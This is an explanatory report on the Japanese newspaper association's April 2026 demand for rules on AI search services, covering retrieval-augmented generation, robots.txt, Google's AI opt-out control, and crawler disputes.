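# The Japanese newspaper association's call for rules on AI search services

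## What is AI search, and how does a news article end up in an answer?

On 20 April 2026 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called on the Japanese government to set rules for AI search services. These services answer a query by looking up web pages and using a language model to write a response from them. The association sees a growing risk that they free-ride on news stories (profit from them without permission or payment) and infringe copyright, according to Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services*. It also wants Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI answers without leaving ordinary search, as MLex reported in *Japan newspaper association calls on Google to allow opt-out of news* (2026).

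The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association goes by NSK, from its Japanese name, Nihon Shinbun Kyokai. Founded in July 1946, it is a body of news companies rather than of journalists, and daily newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters fund and run it, according to its English website. Advertising Week's *Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association* lists 130 members as of April 2015, including 22 broadcasters and four news agencies. Most members are newspapers, and their circulation is falling. 阿部 (2026), in *2025年の新聞界*, a review of the year by an NSK staff member, puts the combined circulation of the 104 member papers at 24.9 million in October 2025, down 6.6% from a year before. Nihon Shinbun Kyokai's *Circulation and Diffusion Rate* has higher totals because it counts a morning and evening set as two copies, and these fell from 63.2 million in 2010 to 28.2 million in 2025.

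Several NSK members are also suing the American AI search company Perplexity. The Yomiuri, the Asahi and the business daily Nikkei filed their suits in August 2025, and in December the Mainichi, the Sankei and the news agency Kyodo sent the company letters of protest. NSK's chair, Shiro Nakamura, who also chairs the Asahi, told foreign correspondents in November 2025 that "journalism should not tolerate freeloading," as The Japan Times (2025) reported.

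### From a newspaper's website to an answer

In an invented example, a regional newspaper posts a story on its website at six in the morning, reporting that engineers have found corrosion in the cables of a local bridge and that the prefecture will close it for eight months. The reporter spent two weeks obtaining the engineers' findings, and no other outlet has the story yet.

After a newspaper publishes an article online, the page is visited by a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. Search companies run crawlers around the clock. Before copying the page, a compliant crawler checks robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. The newspaper can use this file to allow one company's crawler and disallow another's if it knows their names. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Even so, the Japan Newspaper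 Publishers & Editors Association (NSK) called the file "an extremely effective aid" in its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), because it lets a publisher refuse clearly and puts very little burden on the crawler's operator. NSK also knows that some operators ignore the file or hide their crawlers' names.

Suppose the newspaper admits the crawler. The crawler downloads the bridge story, and the search company now holds a first copy of it.

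The company then indexes the article. It records which words appear on which pages, like the index at the back of a book, so that it can find the story again in a fraction of a second. AI search systems often also cut the article into passages and turn each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system can then match a question about when "the crossing" will reopen to a story that only ever calls it a bridge. Building such a database also involves copying, as a government copyright panel noted in guidance that the legal scholar 成原 discusses at length in *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題*. In its slides for a government panel, *「生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード」策定に対する意見* (2026), NSK (日本新聞協会) called the documents that a system stores for consultation "knowledge data". The company running the AI service need not have collected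 those documents itself, since some firms specialise in gathering data for others.

Suppose a commuter asks an AI search service how long a bridge will be closed. The service searches its index, ranks the results and selects a few passages, perhaps from the newspaper's story and a notice on the prefecture's site. Some services also fetch the page again from the newspaper's site at this point, or do so instead of using a stored copy. The service then places the passages in the language model's input with the commuter's question, which creates another copy, though possibly a short-lived one. The model writes its answer from these passages. This technique of retrieving relevant documents for a model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It is nearly indispensable for news, because a model on its own has no information about that morning's events. As 成原 points out, RAG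 allows it to answer from current reports.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its ordinary search results, follow this pattern. According to NLI Research Institute (2025), a language model condenses the results that the search engine returns for a query into a short explanation. Summaries don't appear for every query. Google's system uses signals in the results and elsewhere to determine when to show one.

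The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short chunk of text, based on everything already in its input. With the newspaper's passages there, it is likely to write a sentence about corroded cables and eight months. That sentence may carry over only the facts, or it may reproduce whole phrases, in which case the service sends the commuter another copy of part of the article. The difference matters under copyright law. The model can also get the story wrong, for example by turning eight months into eight weeks, with the newspaper's name beside the mistake. NSK was already complaining in July 2024 that AI search engines reuse or alter articles inappropriately and return inaccurate responses, The Express Tribune reported.

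Finally, the service shows links to its sources next to the answer or below it. A commuter who wants to know how the engineers missed the corrosion, or whether the buses will run, may click through to the newspaper. One who only wanted the date will probably stop at the answer. A search that ends on the results page, with no visit to a source site, is called a zero-click search. Such searches are older than generative AI, since Google has long shown the weather and football scores on the results page, but a football score doesn't take two weeks of reporting to obtain, as the date did.

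An ordinary list of results would have shown the commuter a headline and a line or two of text. That might have been enough if the headline mentioned the eight months, but more often it is a reason to click. 成原 quotes NSK's 2024 statement that search with generative AI is not "giving directions" but "revealing the answer".

The visit matters because the newspaper can use it to show advertisements and sell subscriptions. 田邉 (2025) explains in *ゼロクリックで完結する情報検索*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, that the older kind of search sustained publishers by sending them readers, who brought in advertising money. Digital advertising brings newspapers relatively little, however. 阿部 cites the advertising agency Dentsu's estimate that advertising on newspapers' digital media came to 19.5 billion yen in 2024, against 341.7 billion yen for advertising in the papers themselves.

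An article can also reach an answer through a contract, without being crawled. Since April 2025, Kyodo has supplied its latest news to Google for use in the Gemini app's answers, under an agreement the two companies signed that March.

### Training, retrieval and ordinary listing

A technology company can do at least three things with the bridge story, and people who publicly debate "AI using news" tend to treat them as one.

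A search engine can list a news story in its ordinary results. To do this, it needs a copy of the story and an index. The reader gets a headline, a snippet and a link.

An AI search service can retrieve a news article to answer a question. The language model uses passages from the article for that one answer, but the model itself does not change. The next person's question starts the process again.

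A developer can also train a model on the story. Training happens before anyone asks a question, often months before, so the model that answers the commuter at eight o'clock cannot have trained on a story published at six. During training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its billions of parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A single news story changes those parameters only slightly. It does not normally leave a document that the model can look up, date and link to, although models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text.

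| | Ordinary listing | Retrieval for an AI answer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | At each search | At each question | Before the model's release |
| What the company holds | A copy of the page and an index | A copy or a fresh download, often with vectors | A training collection, then a changed model |
| What the reader sees | Headline, snippet, link | A written answer, usually with links | Usually nothing traceable to one article |
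| Can this morning's story appear? | Yes | Yes | No |

A publisher may welcome one of these uses and object to another. Most newspapers want the listing because it brings readers. Refusing training does not by itself keep an article out of AI answers, because a model that never trained on the newspaper can still be given its stories when a user asks a question. Retrieval can be hard to refuse without also giving up the listing. Google does not distinguish between the two when it indexes a page, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026), so one crawler visit can supply both the list of links and the summary above it.

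The present dispute is mainly about retrieval, though the coverage doesn't always make this clear. Jiji Press, in its English report on the April statement, said publishers were refusing "AI training". MLex, summarising NSK's position the next day, described an opt-out from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Both features answer questions, and they could still use the day's news if publishers opted out only of training. NSK has also objected to unlicensed training since 2023, but a newspaper's most valuable articles are the ones it published today, and those reach readers of AI answers through retrieval.

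Publishers do not object to the technique itself, and Nikkei uses it in its own service, ASK! NIKKEI. Subscribers type questions that occur to them while reading, and an AI system answers from the paper's articles. 阿部 notes that the service won the industry's technology prize for 2025. Unlike an outside AI search service, Nikkei owns the articles, and its readers stay with Nikkei.

### The services and their use in Japan

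In December 2025, the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the country's competition authority, announced an inquiry into AI search. Jiji Press' *Japan Watchdog to Investigate AI Online Search Services* (2025) named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and Japan's LY Corp as the companies the inquiry was likely to cover.

Perplexity began in 2022 as an AI search company and has no older search business to protect. Microsoft added a chat assistant to its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI's ChatGPT started as a chatbot and gained its search feature in October 2024. Such a chatbot can answer from its training alone, but it is doing AI search, in the sense that concerns publishers here, only when it looks things up.

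Google's AI search features are new, but they matter because they appear on a search page that people already use. Google introduced AI Overviews to Japanese readers in a blog post on 16 August 2024 and launched AI Mode in Japanese on 9 September 2025. 田邉 considers the AI Mode launch the point when AI search took hold in Japan. LY Corp, which runs Yahoo Japan and the messaging app LINE, now has a conversational service called Agent i that users can open from both apps. The company's presentation, *LINEヤフーの提供するAI Agentの概要と方針* (葭沢, 2026), lists gathering information among the service's uses and describes web search as a business undergoing disruptive change.

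It is hard to say how many people in Japan use AI search, because the best official figures cover generative AI as a whole. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 58.8% of respondents in Japan had used a generative AI service, up from 26.7% a year earlier, as 総務省's *個人におけるAI利用* reports. Part of that increase comes from a change in the sample. The ministry surveyed 1,236 people online in January and February 2026 and included 15- to 19-year-olds for the first time; without them the figure is 52.2%, still nearly double the previous year's, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). The share of the whole population is presumably lower, because the survey was conducted online and left out people aged 70 and over.

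*10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026) reports that a second official survey, for the government's Consumer Commission, found a similar level of use, at 55% of people aged ten and over. Among users, 72% said they used conversational AI. That raw figure gives users in their seventies and older as much weight as teenagers, because the commission questioned 103 men and 103 women from each of seven age bands (消費者委員会, *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果*, 2026).

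Neither headline figure measures AI search. Some of these people use a chatbot only to draft emails, while someone who reads the summary at the top of a Google results page may not think of it as using generative AI and may well have answered no. The ministry's question about how people obtain information or advice is closer to measuring AI search. 総務省's *人間の情報行動・情報空間とAI* reports that roughly 20% to 30% of those aged 15 to 29 said they relied on AI alone or mainly on AI, and that respondents in Japan as a whole relied more on other means than those in the United States, Germany or China.

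## What did the newspaper association ask for on 20 April 2026, and why then?

On 20 April 2026, NSK published 「AI検索サービスに関する声明」 ("Statement on AI Search Services"). Its earlier comments on generative AI, which began in May 2023, were mostly about AI companies in general. The new statement covers services that answer questions using information from the web, and in it NSK singled out Google.

### The case NSK made

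NSK claimed that AI search services are structurally prone to collecting online content without permission, Jiji Press reported. It also sees the problem growing. According to a Yomiuri report carried in English by Asia News Network, NSK described some services that fetch articles without the news organisation's knowledge and others that fetch them after the organisation has refused.

NSK's June 2025 statement gave some evidence that AI services were ignoring refusals. It reported that AI answers listed members' articles as references even though those members had used robots.txt to refuse. It named no service and gave no count. Some companies may not know that they are doing anything wrong. An NSK representative told a government panel on 21 April 2026 that certain AI developers had never heard of the official Japanese guidance on AI and copyright, and that foreign developers were often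 unsure whether Japanese law applied to them (minutes in 内閣官房, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）*, 2026).

From all this NSK concluded that "there is a limit to what the rights-holder can do," and that the state has to step in.

Newspapers spend what they earn from articles on further reporting, which NSK calls the cycle of content reproduction. NSK argued that if AI services free-ride on the articles, this cycle will break and news organisations will have to cut coverage. That would harm democracy, which depends on accurate information.

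That last part is a forecast, and the damage was not yet visible in newspapers' accounts. 阿部 reports that 85 newspaper companies had total sales of 1.31 trillion yen in the 2024 financial year, up 0.2%, the first rise in 13 years. Income from selling papers fell by 3.0% and advertising by 1.6%, but growth in other business offset the losses. Digital business brought in an average of only 2.48% of revenue at 63 general newspapers. With so little money coming from the web, AI search can hardly have done much damage to the accounts by then. NSK's worry makes more sense if it is about the income papers will need as print keeps shrinking.

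### What it wanted, and from whom

NSK made demands of both the government and Google. According to Jiji, it asked the government to revise the copyright system, for example by legally requiring AI businesses to respect refusals. Ignoring a publisher's robots.txt file would then be unlawful in itself.

The reports differ on whom NSK asked for an opt-out from Google's AI search. MLex reported that NSK asked Google, while the Yomiuri reported that NSK asked the government to introduce an opt-out system as quickly as possible. The two accounts are compatible, because Google could offer the choice voluntarily and the government could require it if Google did not.

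Along with this demand, NSK accused Google of using its position in search to force publishers to supply content to its AI features, and said this may break the Antimonopoly Act. The Yomiuri's English version calls the suspected offence "abuse of a dominant position". MLex calls it "abuse of a superior bargaining position", which is the Japanese offence of imposing unfair terms on a dependent party. MLex's translation is better because a company can commit that offence without being a monopolist.

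NSK also asked for more openness about how AI search services use content. It wanted the government to strengthen its Principle Code and finish it sooner. This non-binding code, which covered intellectual property and transparency for generative AI companies, was still in draft that April. Although NSK pressed for speed throughout, it told the government to draw up the rules with a long-term perspective.

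### Refusing training or refusing search?

Jiji said the publishers' refusals and the proposed legal duty were both about AI training, while the Yomiuri wrote about AI search and did not mention training.

The original statement supports the Yomiuri on the main point. Its title and the opt-out it requests are both about AI search, according to MLex, which published the Japanese text beneath its summary. At the hearing the next day, NSK likewise told the panel that the statement explained how the spread of AI search was making content harder to protect.

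Jiji may still have been partly right about the legal duty. NSK has long wanted companies to respect refusals of both "training and utilization", in the words of its 2025 English text, but reporters tend to mention only training. The Yomiuri itself did this in June 2025. Asia News Network's *Japan newspaper group calls on AI companies to get permission* (2025) described that year's statement as a call for permission to train AI on news, though NSK had covered retrieval at length. Specialists make the same mistake. At the April hearing, NSK complained that one control governs both ordinary search and AI search, and a panel member named Tamura restated this as a problem of keeping articles out of training.

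Most of this coverage comes from NSK members, including Jiji, Kyodo and the Yomiuri, which is suing Perplexity. Foreign outlets often republish these members' reports rather than adding independent coverage, as Asia News Network does with the Yomiuri and the Kazakh agency Kazinform does with Kyodo. Neither Jiji's English report on the April statement nor the Yomiuri's included a reply from Google. MLex has no such stake, but it only summarised what NSK had written. The reports are good evidence of what NSK demanded, but much weaker evidence that its complaints are true.

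### Three years of statements

NSK published its first opinion on generative AI on 17 May 2023, two days before the G7 summit in Hiroshima. It did not mention AI search. The main complaint was about training, which a 2018 amendment to the Copyright Act allows in principle without permission. NSK pointed out that European publishers, unlike Japanese ones, could refuse commercial use of this kind. It acknowledged that the 2018 debate had been about helping Japan build its own search engine, with little said about AI, and that rights holders had not expected the change to cause them trouble.

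In its 2023 opinion, NSK worried that AI would flood the internet with false information and reveal sensitive personal data. It also worried about the market for newspaper archives, which papers were already selling to AI developers. It wanted developers to disclose whose news they had used and the government to act before unauthorised use became entrenched, because court rulings would take years. 阿部 recalls in *2023年の新聞界* that AI training remained the industry's concern for the rest of that year.

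On 30 October 2023 NSK followed with a paper on its "basic thinking" about generative AI (「生成AIに関する基本的な考え方」), which set out a general position rather than reacting to events. On 7 November it presented its case to the government's panel on intellectual property in the AI era, speaking after Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, according to the panel's minutes. The same panel heard NSK again in April 2026.

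NSK turned its criticism to AI search in a statement on 17 July 2024, a month before Google introduced AI Overviews to Japanese readers. Takeuchi and Mashiko (2024) reported in *News media groups warn of 'free riding' by AI* that NSK accused AI-powered search engines of "free-riding" on news. NSK also argued that services such as those of Google and Microsoft probably infringe copyright, because their responses often resemble the articles behind them. It told the companies to get consent, and to make sure that their services were accurate and reliable before launching them, according to Kazinform's *Japanese media say AI search infringes copyright, urge legal reform*.

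In December 2024 NSK sent the government its views on the intellectual property plan for 2025. The government publishes this plan around June each year to set out its policy on protecting and using intellectual property, so commenting on it gave NSK a regular chance to influence policy. In February 2025 NSK presented its case to the committee working on the plan.

The June 2025 statement was the most practical of the series. NSK wanted a rule requiring every company that collects data, including those that collect it for others, to disclose the names of its crawlers, and a place where publishers could easily look those names up. It also asked for a technical standard that would let a site block AI crawlers while admitting search crawlers. It was concerned about new products, including "deep research" tools, which analyse large numbers of articles to write an answer, and platforms on which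 users can republish collages of articles as websites. NSK argued that copyright and competition law would not be enough and demanded measures beyond both.

By the end of 2025 NSK had lost patience with voluntary measures. In an opinion on the government's AI basic plan, dated 27 November, it called new legislation urgent and doubted that many companies would become transparent voluntarily. It wrote that there had been hardly any progress on contracts and payment. It proposed that the government consider, when buying AI systems, whether the developer had cleared the rights to its data. It also complained that the government had given the public less than a week to comment.

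The November opinion also contains an early form of the competition argument. Draft government guidelines warned against companies exploiting a strong position to collect data unfairly. NSK called this passage extremely important and asked the government to confirm that it covered crawlers, which take content without a contract.

NSK's December 2025 opinion for the next intellectual property plan mostly repeated the complaint. "There is no end to generative AI services that use content without permission," it wrote, as quoted in Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Calls for Protecting Content from AI* (2025). In January 2026, NSK commented on the draft Principle Code and asked, among other things, that companies disclose the stored documents their AI systems consult as well as their training data.

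NSK's arguments about the right to know and the cost of reporting stayed much the same for three years, while its focus moved from AI training to AI search. By April 2026 its complaint had become more specific, citing one company, two named products and a suspected breach of a particular law.

### Why April

The most immediate occasion for the statement was the panel's hearing on the Principle Code the next morning, 21 April. The government had collected 2,161 comments on the draft by late January and was now hearing from interested groups before revising it. NSK spoke first and mentioned its statement almost at once. Two days later, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association made much the same argument about zero-click search and free riding. NSK gave no public reason for choosing 20 April, but a statement published the day before the hearing would reach the panel while it could still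 change the code.

Competition authorities were also looking at Google. The JFTC had begun its inquiry into AI search in December, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had proposed that Google give publishers more control over its AI features. NSK based its demands for an opt-out and for transparency partly on the British proposal, according to the Yomiuri. There was some reason to think such pressure worked, because Google announced almost immediately after the British proposal that it would explore ways for publishers to opt out of its AI search features, as the American trade body News/Media Alliance noted.

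### Why NSK thinks publishers cannot solve this alone

At the hearing, NSK argued that law, technology and contracts, the three ways publishers can protect their articles, are all inadequate.

Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for the scale of the problem. NSK points out in its slides that AI services produce answers instantly and in enormous numbers, whereas a court considers particular infringements. Publishers also struggle to gather evidence, since most of what they need to prove happens inside another company's systems.

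A panel member, Okada, tested this claim. Some commenters on the draft code thought existing court procedures for obtaining evidence were enough, and Okada asked whether the newspapers suing Perplexity had found them inadequate. NSK replied that the heaviest burden comes before a case begins. Staff must spend a long time collecting and analysing material to decide whom to sue, and many more services look suspicious than the newspapers could sue. NSK said information disclosed under the code would help them choose. Okada also asked why a voluntary code would get information out of a company if the courts cannot, but NSK did not answer this. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies on both sides of the dispute, had the same doubt. It saw little reason for a company to volunteer damaging information to someone preparing to sue it.

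NSK complained that robots.txt gives publishers too little control, because operators ignore the file, hide or disguise their crawlers, or buy the data from someone else, and because Google ties AI search to ordinary search. NSK acknowledged that newer technical tools are appearing, but could not tell whether they would work or become standard. Tamura agreed that the draft code should recognise the risk of a single control for both kinds of search. But he did not want companies to have to obey every machine-readable signal a website might invent, and suggested limiting the rule to standardised ones.

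Contracts fail because of the other two failures. Publishers don't know what to charge if they can't see how an AI company uses their articles, and AI companies have little reason to pay for articles they can take anyway. The largest AI companies can also outlast any newspaper in a negotiation. The Content Overseas Distribution Association, an anti-piracy body that spoke after NSK, compared its dealings with American AI developers to a Little League team playing a major league club. NSK's account is too pessimistic as a general rule, since Kyodo has an agreement with Google, but it fits smaller papers better.

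NSK proposed transparency as the remedy for all three. If companies disclosed their crawlers and data sources, publishers could gather evidence and block crawlers by name, and both sides would know what they were negotiating over. When another panel member asked how this would work with foreign companies, NSK said the government should press them to follow the code and make compliance a condition of subsidies. It said stricter measures could wait until the government had seen what soft law achieved. This was milder than its position a day earlier, when it was calling for a legal duty to respect refusals. The most likely explanation is that NSK thought it could get the code quickly, while legislation would take a longer campaign. Its January opinion had already asked the government to consider legislation promptly if companies did not follow the code.

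In October 2026, NSK also joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers seeking fair terms for AI's use of their content, along with The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist, according to *パブリッシャー連合SPUR、加盟80団体超へ ニューヨーク・タイムズや日本新聞協会も参加* (久遠, 2026). The coalition now has more than 80 member organisations in 20 countries, and its work centres on a shared technical standard, the Content Telemetry Standard.

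## Why can't newspapers simply block AI search?

Newspapers can block some AI search crawlers, namely those that identify themselves accurately and obey robots.txt. Since 31 August 2026, they have also been able to remove a site from Google's AI answers while keeping it in ordinary search results, which was impossible when NSK published its April statement. Neither measure stops crawlers that ignore robots.txt, use a false name or belong to a company that resells the text.

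### A sample robots.txt file

Suppose the regional newspaper with the bridge story wants readers to find it on Google, but doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles or answer questions from them. Its robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
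Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the line below it sets the rule for that crawler. The slash stands for the whole site, and the asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name.

| Lines for | Ordinary search | Training | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot (allow) | Google can list the articles | No effect; Google-Extended governs this | Google can use the articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
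| Google-Extended (disallow) | No effect | Refuses training of Google's Gemini models | Refuses use in the Gemini app, but not in AI Overviews or AI Mode |
| GPTBot (disallow) | No effect | Refuses training by OpenAI | No effect |
| OAI-SearchBot (disallow) | No effect on Google or Bing | No effect; GPTBot governs this | Refuses use in ChatGPT's search results |
| ChatGPT-User (disallow) | No effect | No effect | Probably no effect |
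| All others (allow) | Bing and others can list the articles | Unnamed companies may collect the articles | Unnamed services may fetch the articles |

OpenAI uses separately named programs for training and search, so a newspaper can refuse each one separately in its robots.txt file. Another program, ChatGPT-User, opens web pages when a user's question requires it. OpenAI has dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt on those visits, according to PPC Land, a trade news site for digital marketing. A newspaper can still block ChatGPT-User in the file, but doing so will probably have little effect.

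The last two lines admit every crawler that the newspaper hasn't named. If the newspaper changed "Allow" to "Disallow" there, it would also refuse Microsoft's Bing, and would have to name each crawler it still wanted. A public list of crawler names, which NSK has asked for, would make that much easier.

Even with all these refusals, Google can still use the bridge story in AI Overviews, because the first two lines let Googlebot in.

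### Why the file fails against Google's AI answers

According to Google's guidance for website owners, its AI answers draw on the same index as its ordinary search results. Googlebot fills that index, so a newspaper has no separate AI crawler to block. If it disallowed Googlebot, Google couldn't read its articles for ordinary search either. Google justifies this in *AI features and your website* by saying that AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions."

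The Google-Extended lines determine what Google may do with the copies its existing crawlers make of a site. No separate crawler visits under that name, according to Google's list of crawlers. A refusal covers the Gemini app, Vertex AI (a Google service for businesses that build on its models) and the training of future Gemini models. It also limits training of the models that write Google's AI search answers, but those models can still use the newspaper's articles when answering a question.

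Google told the British Parliament that Google-Extended is an effective way for publishers to avoid "grounding", its term for giving a model retrieved text to answer from, without opting out of Search. This is accurate for Gemini and Vertex AI, the products under discussion, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about AI search in general.

Before June 2026, publishers' other option was to use snippet controls, which go in a page's code rather than in robots.txt. The strictest, nosnippet, forbids Google to show text from the page. This also keeps the page out of Google's AI answers, which use only pages that Google may show with a snippet. However, nosnippet also removes the text under the headline in ordinary search results, where Google may still show a thumbnail, according to PPC Land. Another control, max-snippet, limits the length of the text.

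A publisher can instead use data-nosnippet to hide chosen passages. The newspaper could hide the sentence that gives the eight months, which would remove the date from both the ordinary snippet and the AI answer. That might suit it well for this story, since readers who see the date in an ordinary snippet may also decide not to visit the site. But somebody would have to pick the valuable sentences in every article, and Google could still use the rest.

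Snippet controls can also be slow to take effect on articles already online. Google says it may take several days to several months to crawl a page again and detect a new control. A newspaper can add the control to a new story before publishing it, so the delay mostly affects its archive.

None of these tools cleanly separated AI features from ordinary results, as Search Engine Journal, another trade site, noted when Google first said it was exploring an opt-out. NSK's April complaint was therefore right on this point. A newspaper that wanted to leave AI Overviews had to leave Google's results altogether or accept a worse listing.

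### The control that Google added in June

In February 2026 a senior Google executive told a publishing conference in London that keeping pages out of AI Overviews while still ranking them normally in search would be a huge engineering project, PPC Land reports. On 3 June Google announced that it was testing a control to do this, the same day that Britain's competition authority ordered it to give publishers the choice.

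The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for website owners. Sites are included in AI features by default, but their owners can exclude them. If an owner has registered a section of a site separately, that section uses the main site's setting unless the owner changes it.

Exclusion applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google stops showing the site's links in these features and stops using its articles to write the answers. This generally takes a day or two, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*, though some content can remain longer. The setting does not affect training, so the newspaper would still need its Google-Extended lines.

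A site that opts out of Google's AI features should not rank lower in ordinary search results, because Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use that choice as a ranking signal outside those features.

Google gave British sites the control first. It opened the control to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to a company notice quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Japanese newspapers can therefore use it, which gives them the basic choice that NSK asked for in April.

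The choice is still crude. A newspaper can exclude its whole site or a section that it has registered separately, but not yet a single article, so it can't easily withhold its bridge exclusive and leave the rest of the local news in. The British order gives Google until 3 March 2027 to provide control over individual pages. A publisher also has to leave all the AI features or none, so it can't stay in AI Overviews, where its links might be quite prominent, and refuse AI Mode.

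A larger weakness is that the newspaper can only withdraw its own pages. Google warns that content from other sites will remain in its AI features and may look similar. If a rival rewrites the bridge story and doesn't opt out, the commuter still gets the eight-month figure from the AI answer, perhaps with a link to the rival. Opting out helps a newspaper most when it has material that nobody else can copy quickly, or when its competitors opt out too.

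### Who has used it

The available accounts suggest that few publishers have tried Google's AI opt-out, though there seems to be no public count. In November, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quoted Chris Dicker, whose company owns the British review site Trusted Reviews, as saying that "everyone is holding off." The Economist had not tested the control either. Both publishers are British, so they are weak evidence of what Japanese newspapers have done.

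Dicker's reason was that publishers couldn't tell whether opting out would lose them a few visits or a large part of their audience. Google had been telling them how often their links appeared in its AI features, but not how often anyone clicked on them.

One site opted out of Google's AI features to test the effect. Those features had been sending it an estimated 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). There were signs that its ordinary search listings did better after it opted out. If so, it lost less than 21% overall, because some readers who would have come through an AI answer came through the ordinary results instead. This estimate comes from a single site, and a newspaper's readers may behave differently.

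On 1 December 2026, Google began showing sites worldwide click figures for its AI search features. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's statement that, among sites appearing in these features every day, half had a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a visit) there than in Search overall. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) looked at a set of websites the same day and found a lower rate in AI features on most of them. Wilson-Beales acknowledges that these sites weren't a fair sample of the web, and the findings are compatible with Google's claim, since the other half of sites could have had lower rates.

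A newspaper can see from the new figures how many visits it puts at risk by opting out, but not how many it would lose. To find that out, it would have to opt out for a while and watch its total traffic.

News publishers may have another reason not to block AI search. By July 2026 Google was placing Top Stories, its row of current headlines, inside some AI Overviews, and sites excluded from the Overviews may lose their place in that row, according to *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026). NewzDash, which tracks news in search results, looked at British results for trending topics that had a Top Stories row and found the row inside the AI Overview in about 17% of them, though it gave no sample size. It also found that the separate row did not appear in those cases, Search Engine Journal reports. Google has not confirmed that excluded sites lose their place.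 If they do, a newspaper's headline could be missing from searches for the day's news.

Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot payment deals if they opt out of AI Overviews, according to Tobitt (2026) in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*.

### Crawlers that ignore the file or hide from it

The Search Console control binds only Google. Against other services a newspaper starts with robots.txt, which some operators ignore, according to NSK.

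Some of this disregard is open policy, as with ChatGPT-User. The usual argument is that a program opening one page at a person's request is more like a browser than a crawler. That distinction is reasonable if the person then reads the page, but less convincing if they read only an answer written from it, which is the case that worries publishers.

Crawlers that disguise themselves are harder to block. A crawler supplies its own name with each request, and its operator can send the name of an ordinary browser instead. The newspaper then has to recognise the crawler from other evidence, such as how fast it requests pages or which network it comes from. Blocking it requires software that can refuse requests, because a text file cannot. In July 2026, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, gave all its customers tools to manage AI crawlers according to whether they are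 used for search, for training or as a user's agent.

Some publishers now admit only the crawlers they have approved. *生成AI対策の連合体に朝日新聞が参加* (アヨハタ, 2026) reports that the American publisher People Inc. blocks all but about 38 crawlers and says it has lost neither revenue nor traffic. If that result holds elsewhere, strict blocking does less harm than many newspapers probably fear. But it doesn't solve the Google problem, because a newspaper that wants search traffic has to approve Googlebot.

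Finally, an AI company can buy the text from a firm that has already collected it. The AI company then never visits the newspaper's site, so a rule against its crawler has no effect. Miso, an AI company, tested how easily a buyer could do this by requesting articles from 250 paid news sites in Britain and the EU through ten scraping services, which fetch web pages for customers. It got most of the article text on 96% of the sites, アヨハタ reports.

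The 96% figure supports NSK's claim that publishers can't protect their articles with technology alone, even on sites that charge for access. But Miso measured what a determined buyer could get, not what share of crawlers ignore robots.txt or how many AI companies buy text this way. The figure also comes from Europe, and Japanese paywalls may be stronger or weaker.

In the United States, publishers are asking for a law against disguised bots. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act on 18 November 2026, with support from both parties. The bill would ban operators from hiding a bot's identity or purpose when the bot damages or burdens a website, and from passing a bot off as a human in connection with generative AI. Violators could face fines. The bill builds on a House bill from July and adds protections for journalists and researchers. The New York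 Times, the Guardian and Reddit are among 131 organisations that signed a letter of support.

The bill has not become law, and it would cover only part of NSK's complaint. It targets deception, so it apparently would not cover a crawler that gave its real name and ignored robots.txt. Whether a publisher's refusal through robots.txt has legal force in Japan is a separate question of copyright law.

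### A common signal, but for training

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each announced that they would honour a common signal in robots.txt. A publisher could then refuse several companies at once, without knowing the name of every crawler. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary. The newspaper would add two lines to its file:

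```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The name in the first line refers to a use of the pages, not to a crawler, and the second line disallows that use for the whole site. Crawlers may still visit and copy the pages, because the signal expresses a preference about how the copies are used.

The signal covers very little besides training. ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026) explains that the signal defines AI training as using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model. Retrieval doesn't change those parameters, so the newspaper could refuse training through the signal and still find its story in an AI Overview the same day.

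Google makes one exception. If a site refuses training through the signal and has no explicit Google-Extended setting, Google will treat it as refusing Google-Extended too. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), this would also keep the site's articles out of answers in the Gemini app. It would not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google-Extended has never governed.

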